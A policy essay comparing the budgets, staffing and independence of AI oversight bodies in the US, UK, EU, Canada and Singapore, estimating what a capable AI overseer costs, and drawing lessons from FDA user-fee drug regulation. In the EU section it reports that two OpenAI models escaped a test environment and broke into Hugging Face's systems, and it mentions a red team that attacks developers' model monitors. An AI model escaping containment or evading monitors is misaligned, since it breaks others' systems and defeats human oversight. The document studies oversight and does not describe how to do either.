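CAISSI ran into trouble in 2026 even though Congress had raised NIST's AI appropriation from $51 million to $56 million. In April the centre's new director lost his job within days of taking it. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director since then. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems.

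Control of the centre then began to shift to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

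The Associated Press (AP) reported in November that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer AP's specific questions. The other report describes a planned transfer and AP's an informal request, but both have CAISSI staff answering to the White House.

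Critics told AP that this could politicise findings on subjects such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, or lead officials to soften or bury results to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The funding argument has some merit. CAISSI was the only part of NIST for which the administration requested an increase, and NIST justified the increase by citing the president's AI Action Plan, so White House favour does seem to help. However, the centre earned that favour while it still worked under NIST, since the request reached Congress in the spring, before the reported transfer, and budget requests take many months to prepare. The White House office that Kratsios runs also has little money to share. Its $8.0 million budget is unchanged from the year before, and the House Science Committee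 (2026) lists the same request for 2027. Any extra money for CAISSI would still have to come from Congress, where some members have already asked why the centre went quiet.

The halt in publication also weakens NIST's case for the increase, which included a promise of more published reports. AP didn't establish why the reports stopped. White House pressure could explain it, but so could departures or the lack of a permanent director. The centre kept its appropriation while the public could no longer see its results. Protecting a regulator's income would not prevent this, because an official who controls its staff can change what it does without changing its budget.

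### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. It isn't a separate legal body, and no Act of Parliament sets out its duties or guarantees its continued existence. Ministers created and renamed it by administrative decision. Like CAISI, it needs developers' consent to test models before release.

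DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for the UK AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until March 2030. AP found that the annual budget of CAISI, its American counterpart, was about an eighth as large, although far more of the leading AI companies are American.

The length of the budget matters as much as its size. DSIT's research plans are its first multi-year budget since 2022, and the Campaign for Science and Engineering welcomed the security and ability to plan in its *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025). With four years of expected income, a manager can offer a scientist a secure job or sign a long contract for computing power. CAISI's managers can't easily do either, because they don't know in December how much they may spend in the fiscal year that began in October.

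However, DSIT describes these figures as a guide. It reserves the right to move money between years, take it from programmes that underspend, and "deprioritise" investment that isn't delivering what it expected. It can redirect this money to programmes that drive growth. An institute whose job is to find dangers will often have trouble showing that it drives growth.

Parliament votes money to DSIT every year, and ministers decide how much of it reaches the institute, so the department doesn't need to consult Parliament about each of these changes. A minister who disliked the institute's findings could shrink it with far less publicity than a member of Congress would attract by trying to strike CAISI out of a spending bill. A minister who valued the institute could also enlarge it quickly.

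The budget also falls by 9 percent in the first year, from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million, and then stays flat in cash through 2029/30. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, the 2029/30 budget will buy about 16 percent less than the 2025/26 budget did. DSIT says the money is meant to "maintain current operations". By contrast, the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, more than doubles over the same period, from £184 million to £400 million, and DSIT promises to look for chances to raise it further.

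The institute has probably received enough to keep its present standing for a year or two, but its budget does not grow with the companies it watches. A flat budget might be reasonable if the institute's tests never had to change.

### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has the firmest legal position of the three because its work is based on a binding regulation, the AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, request access to models, evaluate them, and seek fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

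The EU AI Office also gained powers under an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the law gives the office sole responsibility for many AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI systems for law enforcement and courts. The office can now also inspect companies' premises.

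The EU AI Office has a firm legal position, but it isn't independent. It is part of the Commission and has no budget protected from the Commission's control. The EU's Parliament and Council vote on the EU budget each year, within a seven-year spending plan that ends in 2027. Fines go into the general EU budget, so even a very large one wouldn't enlarge the office.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the AI Act, includes a financial statement estimating that the new tasks would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff. The Commission would move 15 from existing jobs and add 38, at a total cost of about €4.1 million in 2026 and €7.7 million in 2027. It left the form's column for fee-funded staff empty. It cited its enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a model, but did not include a fee like the one it charges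 the largest platforms under that law.

Of the 53 new posts, 5 are for permanent officials. The other 48 are temporary, with 43 for contract staff and 5 for experts on loan from national governments. A regulator can fill temporary posts faster, but they bring the "hiring treadmill" that the OECD warns about.

The Digital Europe Programme, which subsidises digital technology, pays for the 38 additional staff. For 2027 the Commission intended to take the money from the programme's AI budget, arguing that this was proper because the changes help to speed up the development and use of AI in Europe. The enforcement staff and the AI projects that the EU subsidises therefore draw on the same limited fund. The programme ends in 2027 with the current spending plan. The office will not know who pays its contract staff in 2028 until the member states unanimously agree on the next plan. It also expects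 to open a test environment for companies' new AI systems in 2028.

The Commission gave a good reason for putting the work in one place. Many national authorities struggle to hire specialists, and an office that already evaluates general-purpose models can reuse its expertise. Member states would also save some money. The arrangement works only if the office gets enough staff, and the Commission admitted that its current staff were fully occupied before the new tasks arrived.

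The EU AI Office's staffing for its hardest work became a public issue in the summer. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), published just before the office's enforcement powers began, reported that 36 people worked in the unit that evaluates models. Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The unit would be among the first to examine such a case, and it would be dealing with some of the richest companies in the world.

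In an open letter, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to expand the AI Act enforcement team from 36 officials to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item. AI Founders treats the 36 as the whole European enforcement team, which overstates the problem, since the AI Office has other units and national authorities enforce many of the Act's rules. Still, it plausibly expects officials to act mainly on complaints in the near term. It thinks systematic checks would become realistic once the team reached about half the requested size.

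The 38 extra posts won't close that gap by themselves. Even if all 53 staff for the new tasks joined the evaluation unit, it would have at most 89 people, and the Commission wants those 53 for supervising AI systems and running the test environment. The letter's figure is what informed outsiders think is reasonable, not a measured requirement, and the Commission hasn't published its own estimate to compare it with.

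### Two smaller institutes

Canada's institute is about as small as CAISSI and has less money, but its funding is committed for longer, so its researchers can plan further ahead. In its 2024 budget, the Canadian government set aside C$50 million over five years, or roughly US$7 million a year. The institute is part of the federal industry department, and some of its research goes through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a separate organisation that funds academics. Like the British and American institutes, it has no statute of its own.

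In 2024, Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to the existing Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University that the government had launched two years earlier with S$50 million. A university can hire researchers without following civil service rules and gives them some distance from ministers. But its researchers cannot compel companies to do anything, and it still depends largely on the same government for funding.

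### Who makes each decision

AI companies don't control any of these budgets, but the money tends to come from government plans to promote AI. NIST justified CAISSI's funding increase as a way to spread American AI and beat foreign competitors. Civil Service World reports that the British institute's £240 million is part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to expand the use of AI. The EU pays for its new enforcement staff from a programme with a similar aim. This can help an overseer because politicians like to fund growth, which is why CAISSI's request did well. But the people who decide the overseer's budget are also responsible for the success of the industry it oversees, and an evaluation that delays a popular product would put those two duties in conflict.

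The table sets the bodies against the four budget decisions described earlier.

| Body | Who sets the amount | Who pays | Who holds the money | Who can withhold or redirect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Congress, yearly, as a ceiling within NIST's budget | US taxpayers | The Treasury, in NIST's account | Congress, in the yearly vote; NIST and the Commerce Department, below the ceiling |
| UK AI Security Institute | DSIT, in a plan that runs to March 2030 | UK taxpayers | DSIT | DSIT's ministers, at any time; Parliament, through its yearly vote on the whole department |
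| EU AI Office | The Commission, within a budget that the Parliament and Council vote yearly | The EU budget, mostly contributions from member states | The Commission | The Commission, by moving staff or money; the Parliament and Council, in the yearly budget |
| Canada's institute | The federal government, in a five-year promise from 2024 | Canadian taxpayers | The industry department | The government, in any later budget; Parliament, in its yearly votes |

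## What a capable AI overseer costs

A government can give an oversight body much less than its work costs, so the budgets above don't show what a capable one would need. Adding up the costs of specialist staff, computing power, secure facilities, and enforcement lawyers gives a better estimate.

### Staff and the pay gap

Britain's AI Security Institute offered researchers and engineers between £65,000 and £145,000 a year in *Control Red Team*, a job advertisement that closed on September 30, 2026. The team attacks the monitoring systems that frontier developers use to catch their models misbehaving, so it needs people who could do similar work for those developers.

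The institute reaches these salaries by hiring outside the government's normal pay framework for digital and data jobs. The top salary consists of £74,605 in base pay and a £70,395 technical allowance. Staff can spend the allowance as they like, according to the AI Security Institute, but the employer's pension contribution of 28.97 percent applies only to base pay. At the institute's second-lowest technical level, the allowance roughly doubles a base of £47,355. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, offers an AI security engineer about as much as that base alone, £45,505 to £51,241 (*AI Security Research Engineer*, 2026).

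AI companies still pay far more. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic advertised many of their American research engineering jobs at $300,000 or more, plus shares. The British institute's top salary is about $193,000, at $1.33 to the pound. London pay is generally lower than San Francisco pay, but both companies also hire in London.

CAISI has less freedom to set pay than the British institute. Most federal employees can't earn more than about $200,000, and even the 15 experts the House bill would exempt couldn't earn $300,000.

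Raising the salaries of 100 evaluators from about £110,000, the middle of the British scale, to $300,000 would close the pay gap at a cost of roughly $15 million a year. The harder problem is political, because the government would be paying engineers more than the ministers they answer to. It still couldn't offer them shares.

Evaluators who can earn more at the companies they examine may also have a conflict of interest. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, sent a team to Anthropic in 2026. One member had been in talks with Anthropic about a job and declined its offer, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

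### Computing power

OpenAI researchers now use AI agents for much of their work. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that is $600,000 a year, so an overseer with 100 evaluators working the same way would need $60 million a year.

The figure is rising too fast for an annual budget. Fortune (2026) reported that the median was just over $600 a day by mid-August, which would have put the bill for 100 evaluators at about $15 million. An overseer that had fixed its budget then would have had a quarter of what it needed by November. Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of agent use there has recently doubled about every month, so the $60 million may already be out of date.

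But an overseer may not need to copy OpenAI. The company doesn't pay list price for its own models, so its researchers can use agents on tasks that wouldn't be worth the price to a customer, including an overseer without a discount. With $60 million, an overseer could instead hire about 350 more evaluators at the middle of the British pay scale, if it could find them. The $60 million is best read as the cost of keeping pace with a developer's own staff.

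It also covers only the agents that help evaluators. Running the model under test many times costs extra, as does renting chips to modify open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For a sense of scale, METR, a small organisation, planned to spend about $5 million in 2026 on each of its main lines of work, such as risk assessment (METR, 2025).

### Secure facilities and lawyers

The British institute's red team sees how several developers monitor their models. Anyone who stole its findings could use them to evade those monitors, so the institute needs secure computers and staff it can trust. Every recruit to the team must pass a basic security check, and the institute strongly prefers people eligible for a counter-terrorist check. The counter-terrorist check usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest clearance usually requires ten. These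 rules shrink an already small pool of candidates, and higher salaries would not make more people eligible.

Legal costs depend on an overseer's powers. CAISI can't issue orders, so it needs few lawyers. The EU AI Office can fine a company up to 3 percent of turnover, which is $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. That company could sensibly spend tens of millions of dollars fighting the fine, and the regulator would have to pay for its own side of the case.

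### An estimate for 150 staff

Suppose an overseer employs 100 evaluators and 50 lawyers, inspectors and support staff, all paid at the middle of the British institute's technical scale. Each employee would cost about $170,000 a year in salary and pension contributions.

| Item | Where the figure comes from | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for 100 evaluators | British institute's scale | $17 million |
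| Pay for 50 other staff | The same scale | $8.5 million |
| AI agents for the evaluators | OpenAI's median use, at list prices | $60 million |
| Computing for the tests themselves | Assumption | $10 million |
| Secure rooms and computers | Assumption | $5 million |
| Outside specialists and legal disputes | Assumption | $10 million |
| Total | | About $110 million |

The three assumptions are plausible guesses, but the total doesn't depend much on them. Doubling all three would add $25 million, while another doubling of agent use would add $60 million. At August's level of agent use, the total would be about $65 million. CAISI's $10 million is a small fraction of any of these totals, and the British institute's £60 million (about $80 million) falls between the August and November totals.

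A developer with 1,000 researchers using AI at OpenAI's median rate would use $600 million of it a year at list prices, more than five times the cost of the whole overseer. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users at OpenAI use about $23,000 of AI a day. Two people using that much every day for a year would exceed the amount Congress allotted to CAISI.

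The companies' resources are also growing much faster than any overseer's budget. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times when he wrote. That rate is unlikely to last, but the British institute's budget is flat until 2030.

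### What companies provide free

Some of these costs never appear in an overseer's accounts because companies cover them. The most valuable contribution is early access to models. The British institute told applicants that they would have access to several frontier models before release, and its red team tests monitors from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. An overseer can't buy this access, because developers don't sell unreleased models. If a developer withdrew its consent, the institute would have to wait for the public release and might never see the company's internal monitors.

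Companies also give computing credits and their engineers' time. An overseer could replace the credits by paying list price, but it couldn't replace the engineers, because evaluators need somebody inside the company to explain what a log or a benchmark score means. A company can end the engineers' help without announcing it, by giving them other work.

Donations for research are easier to trace. Developers contribute to the Alignment Project, a fund that Britain's AI Security Institute runs for outside researchers who study how to make AI systems behave as intended, but they pay nothing towards the institute's own budget. The fund started in July 2025 with over £15 million. A later £12 million brought the total to £27 million, and the institute announced the first 60 grants at the same time.

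The fund's backers include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, several philanthropies and investors, and four companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic. OpenAI says it gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the fund. At list prices, that would pay for a year of AI use by about 12 median OpenAI researchers. AWS promised up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research funder that also backs the fund. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic also gave computing resources. OpenAI board member Zico Kolter sat on the fund's advisory board from its launch, before OpenAI became a donor.

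Money already granted is fairly safe, but any of the companies could decline to give again, and AWS's commitment of "up to" £5 million has no minimum. Losing this funding would mainly affect academics, since the institute's evaluators don't depend on the fund for their pay. A donor could still gain some goodwill at the institute that tests its models, though nothing suggests that the donations have made any test more lenient. Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, questioned whether safety funding of this size can keep pace with the industry's growth.

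### Evidence that Anthropic supplied and redacted

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an outside evaluator can learn from free access and what it must accept in return. Like CAISI and the British institute, METR needs the company's consent.

Between August and October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models, and METR used them mostly to analyse data. At the middle of the British pay scale, the staff time would have cost about $90,000.

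As a condition of access, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, but METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable, and a public regulator would have to protect trade secrets too. But the public had no means to check the main estimate METR published, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

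METR also faced limits before it wrote anything. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. This gives an evaluator a reason to soften its criticism even if nobody threatens it.

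Still, private evidence let METR correct the public record. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research but hadn't yet doubled the pace. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that an unpublished version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold.

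METR also criticised Anthropic earlier in the year, despite depending on its goodwill. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, Anthropic gave it an internal review, some results of its monitoring for faster research, and the questions from a staff survey. Anthropic also showed METR five passages missing from the public version. In May, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was too small and its questions too coarse.

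Redaction isn't always a problem. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR stated that, apart from exceptions it marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. However, a company can decide differently each time. A regulator with the EU AI Office's powers can demand documents, but it needs lawyers to defend the demand and engineers who know which documents to ask for. If the company goes to court, a demand can cost far more than $90,000.

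### Whether AI will make oversight cheaper

Some of these costs should fall. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the price of a given level of language model performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. If that happened again, two years from now the agents in the estimate above would cost $6 million instead of $60 million, and the overseer's total budget would halve. Agents can also do some of the evaluators' work. OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. Monitoring long runs and flagging odd results is a large part of testing a model, and the British institute already relies heavily on language models to automate its attacks and analysis.

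The fall in price applies to a fixed level of performance, but an overseer needs increasingly capable tools to find weaknesses in new models. OpenAI's use of agents, measured at list prices, has been rising as models improve, because better agents are worth using for more tasks. An overseer will probably also get more testing for its money without spending less.

AI lowers some costs much more than others. Repeating an established test, reading thousands of pages of company documents and searching logs for suspicious behaviour all become cheaper. AI helps less with building the systems that tests run on: OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Vetting, secure rooms and court cases will cost about as much as before. Companies can also use AI to produce more documents and longer legal arguments. Cheaper analysis doesn't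 help if a developer refuses to hand over the evidence.

An overseer that automates its work may also depend on the companies it oversees for its tools, as METR did when it used Anthropic's tokens to analyse Anthropic's data. A company could raise the price, cut off the service or, in principle, see what the overseer was looking for. Running open-weight models on the overseer's own machines would avoid this. Epoch AI found that the best models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the leading ones within a year, so the overseer would lose fairly little in routine analysis. That delay would be a serious disadvantage when looking for weaknesses in the newest models.

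## Drug regulators paid by application fees

Since 1992, the FDA, the US medicines regulator, has charged companies for reviewing their new medicines, and the fees now cover most of the cost. Economists, doctors and political scientists have argued for much of that time over whether the fees made medicines less safe. Researchers have studied few other industry-funded regulators so closely.

### How the American system works

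The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) lets the FDA collect two kinds of fee. A company pays an application fee when it asks to sell a new drug. For fiscal 2027 this is $4,600,753 if approval depends on clinical data and half that if it doesn't, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. Once the FDA approves the drug, the company also pays a program fee of $416,857 a year for each strength and form it sells, up to five per application. A pill that comes in three strengths costs its maker about $1.25 million a year in program fees.

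The FDA first calculates the total it needs, using a formula in the act that adds money for inflation, expected workload and new staff to the previous year's base. It then aims to raise 80 percent of the total from program fees and 20 percent from application fees, and divides each share among the payers it expects. A company's fee can therefore fall while the programme grows. The program fee for 2027 is 5.7 percent lower than for 2026, although base revenue rose by almost 6 percent to $1.5 billion, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*.

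Application fees came in 25 percent below the estimate in 2024, but total collections were within about 0.1 percent of the estimate because program fees exceeded theirs, according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. In 2025, program fees fell 5 percent short. Exemptions for rare diseases and waivers for small companies and other cases eliminated the fee for about 43 percent of applications that year, counting a half-fee application as half.

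In return for the money, the FDA promises to decide on 90 percent of standard applications within ten months and 90 percent of priority applications, for drugs that could be a major improvement, within six. For drugs with a new active ingredient, this period begins after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so the deadlines are about twelve and eight months from submission. The FDA makes similar promises about meetings and letters. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* shows that it met all ten of its review goals for applications received in 2024. There is no legal penalty for missing a goal, but companies can raise the FDA's record when the fee program is next renewed.

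Congress must also keep paying. The FDA can collect and spend the fees only if three conditions hold each year:

- Congress gives the whole agency at least as much tax money for salaries and expenses as in 1997, adjusted for inflation.
- An appropriations act specifies the amount of fees the FDA may collect.
- The FDA spends at least as much tax money on drug review as in 1997, again adjusted for inflation.

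These conditions stop Congress from replacing all the tax money with fees, but they set a low minimum. In 2025 the FDA spent $399 million of tax money on drug review, and the minimum was $288 million. Congress could have cut that spending by 28 percent, and the agency's overall appropriation by more than half, without breaking either rule.

The minimum tax contribution that the law requires is low because it follows inflation, while the work of drug review has grown much faster. The minimum has roughly doubled in cash terms since 1997. Fee spending averaged about $58 million a year in the programme's first five years and more than $1 billion a year from 2018 to 2022. In 2025, fees paid for 77 percent of the $1.76 billion the FDA spent on drug review.

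The authority to charge fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and industry negotiate new promises, which they write into a "commitment letter" for Congress. Patient groups and the public can comment on the agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*. Congress has renewed the act six times since 1992, and the current version expires on September 30, 2027.

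### The agreement for 2028 to 2032

Industry representatives at a biotechnology convention in June said the next agreement took 127 negotiating sessions (Orelli 2026, *BIO 2026*). Patient and consumer groups had their sixth consultation meeting in April, a two-hour video call where officials presented a nearly complete deal. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because the industry sessions included technical subgroups on subjects such as manufacturing. Still, companies helped write the agreement, while patient groups mostly commented on it.

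The proposal that the FDA published in August would keep the same review deadlines (Eglovitch, *PDUFA VIII*, 2026). The two main industry associations support it. The FDA could extend a deadline once, by three months, when inspectors find factory problems that the company is trying to fix. Congress would have to enact the fee changes described in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). A company would pay half the application fee if its application included data from at least one early-stage trial in the United States that began after October 1, 2027. Only American companies would qualify for the small-business waiver.

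The drug industry can win a lot in fee talks with the FDA. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reported that the administration had proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that ran their first human trials abroad. The companies instead got a fee cut of about $2 million for running them at home. If the FDA still has to raise the same total, other applicants will make up the difference.

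Industry also won a guarantee that the FDA would have to set aside enough fee money to return its drug-review staff to the 2025 level, and could spend that money only on hiring and keeping reviewers and their colleagues. In spring 2025 the Trump administration had cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA despite its steady income from industry. The health department said the cuts would spare drug reviewers, but reviewers depend on other staff. The FDA ended that fiscal year with $414 million in unspent fees, $117 million more than a year earlier. It attributes the lower spending partly to a one-time cut in operating expenses.

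Consumer advocates raised other objections at the April meeting, which FDA (2026) summarised. They said the agreement contained no measure of whether the fees were producing safer drugs. They also criticised the exclusion of independent researchers from meetings where the FDA and companies would discuss the agency's system for tracking the safety of drugs already on sale.

The health secretary must send the agreement to Congress by January 15, 2027 (Akin, *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, 2026). In November a senior FDA official said that the midterm election results were unlikely to affect the renewal (RAPS, *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*).

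### The European and British systems

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) depend on industry even more than the FDA does. Maryanne Demasi's 2022 investigation for the BMJ, a medical journal, found that industry provided 89 percent of the EMA's budget and 86 percent of the MHRA's, compared with 65 percent of the FDA's budget for human drugs. The FDA figure is lower than the 77 percent above because it includes work other than drug review.

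| | FDA | EMA | MHRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the fees | Congress, through a formula, after the FDA's talks with industry | EU legislators, with adjustments by the Commission | UK ministers, through regulations |
| When the power to charge expires | Every five years | No fixed date | No fixed date |
| Time allowed for a standard new drug | Ten months after a 60-day check | 210 days, excluding pauses | 210 days, excluding pauses |

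The EMA coordinates reviews, but scientists at national regulators do most of the assessment, and the EMA passes part of each fee on to those regulators. Since January 2025, a new EU regulation has tied the fees more closely to the cost of the work. The EMA's review clock stops while a company answers questions, so a slow answer doesn't use up the reviewers' time. The FDA's clock generally keeps running, although a large late submission can extend the deadline by three months.

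The MHRA, which is part of the health department, funds nearly all its work on medicines from fees and much of its work on medical devices from taxes. Before Britain left the EU, the MHRA earned a good deal by assessing drugs for the EMA. It then lost that income, planned to cut about a fifth of its staff, and by 2023 had built up a backlog of clinical trials awaiting permission. A fee-funded regulator can therefore lose capacity when it loses customers, even if the industry is doing well.

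The EMA and the MHRA can keep charging fees without renegotiating with industry every five years. Their experience suggests that a drug regulator can rely on fees and work to deadlines under rules that don't expire.

### Review times before and after 1992

Before 1992, American patients often waited for drugs that patients in Europe could already buy. The FDA had too few reviewers for the applications it received, and people with AIDS protested at its headquarters over the delays. The first fees paid for more reviewers to clear the backlog, according to the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act*.

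The average review time then fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) gives a review time of more than 29 months in 1992 and a median today of 12 months for standard applications and 8 months for priority ones. It also reports that 70 percent of new medicines used to reach another country first, while about 70 percent now reach the United States first.

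The business federation attributes this change directly to the fee programme, but it has an interest in the renewal, and other things were changing too, including the FDA's rules for urgent drugs. In *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the money. They found that reviews sped up as the FDA's review staff grew, and that staff size mattered more than whether fees or taxes paid for it. This suggests that Congress could have cleared most of the backlog with tax money, but for years before 1992 it hadn't.

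In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews saved patients the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by giving them earlier access to drugs. They put the extreme upper limit on the harm at about 56,000 years of life lost, counting everyone whom drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons might have killed. They credited the fee programme with all of the extra speed, which the staffing study makes doubtful, and left out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings. Even so, the benefit would have to be less than half the low estimate to come close to the upper limit on harm.

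### Approvals just before the deadline

The most serious criticism of the programme concerns FDA approvals made shortly before a deadline. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, found that once the act took effect, approvals bunched in the last weeks before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the two months before their deadline had 5.5 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

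Companies withdraw few drugs, so these estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the effect could be modest or very large.

Approvals still bunch around the FDA's time limits. The Chamber of Commerce gives median approval times of 12 and 8 months, which almost exactly match the limits for new active ingredients once the 60-day check is included.

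The FDA prepared a rebuttal as soon as the study appeared, according to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*, and agency officials also debated the study in print. An obvious objection is that reviewers finish easy applications early and use all their time on hard ones. Drugs approved just before the deadline would then be riskier even if the deadline itself did not add to the risk.

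In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used a longer run of data to test whether drugs approved at the deadline had more safety problems because hard cases take about a year to review. They compared these drugs with drugs approved earlier and later in the review, and with drugs that had taken the same length of time before 1992, when there was no such deadline. If hard cases were the explanation, drugs that took a year in the 1980s should have had the same problems. They again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among the drugs approved just before a deadline, and a statistical method that matches similar drugs with each other supported the same conclusion.

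Their data on the FDA's advisory committees, panels of outside experts, suggest how the harm may arise. Work on a drug's label and on how to warn doctors about its risks comes at the end of a review, so it suffers most when time runs short. If that is right, the FDA may be correct to approve the drugs but may be giving doctors poor instructions for using them.

*Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, disputed this analysis as well. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also criticized the 2008 study. The FDA has better access to its own records than outside researchers do, but it was defending its own performance.

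In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Nicholas Downing and colleagues, who had no part in that dispute, examined 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 (32 percent) later had a withdrawal, a black box warning or a safety alert. Drugs approved close to the deadline had these problems at 1.9 times the rate of others. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had them at about half the rate, so speed alone doesn't seem to be the danger. The quickest reviews probably involved the clearest evidence, which supports the FDA's point about easy cases, but the higher rate near the deadline also appears in this separate set of drugs.

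Studies that looked only at review speed disagree. Mary Olson (2008) found more reports of serious side effects for drugs that got faster reviews, while Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang (2008) found no significant link. The number of reports also depends on how many people take a drug and how often doctors report side effects, so neither result is certain.

Regulators also rush when they have no formal deadline. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, describes a study by Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li of drug regulators around the world. Approvals surged at the end of each month and in December, and the drugs approved in those surges had more harmful side effects. The brief suggests spreading approvals more evenly over time, or reviewing some drugs from busy periods again before final approval.

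### Approval standards and monitoring after approval

The FDA now approves drugs on less evidence than it did when the fees began. *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018* (Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2020) found that the share of new drugs supported by at least two main clinical trials fell from 81 percent of those approved in 1995 to 1997 to 53 percent in 2015 to 2017. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* reports that over half of the products it covers from 1980 to 2022 used at least one special designation or faster route. Since 1992, the FDA has approved more than one in ten new drugs based on a substitute measure such as tumour size, before anyone knew whether patients lived longer.

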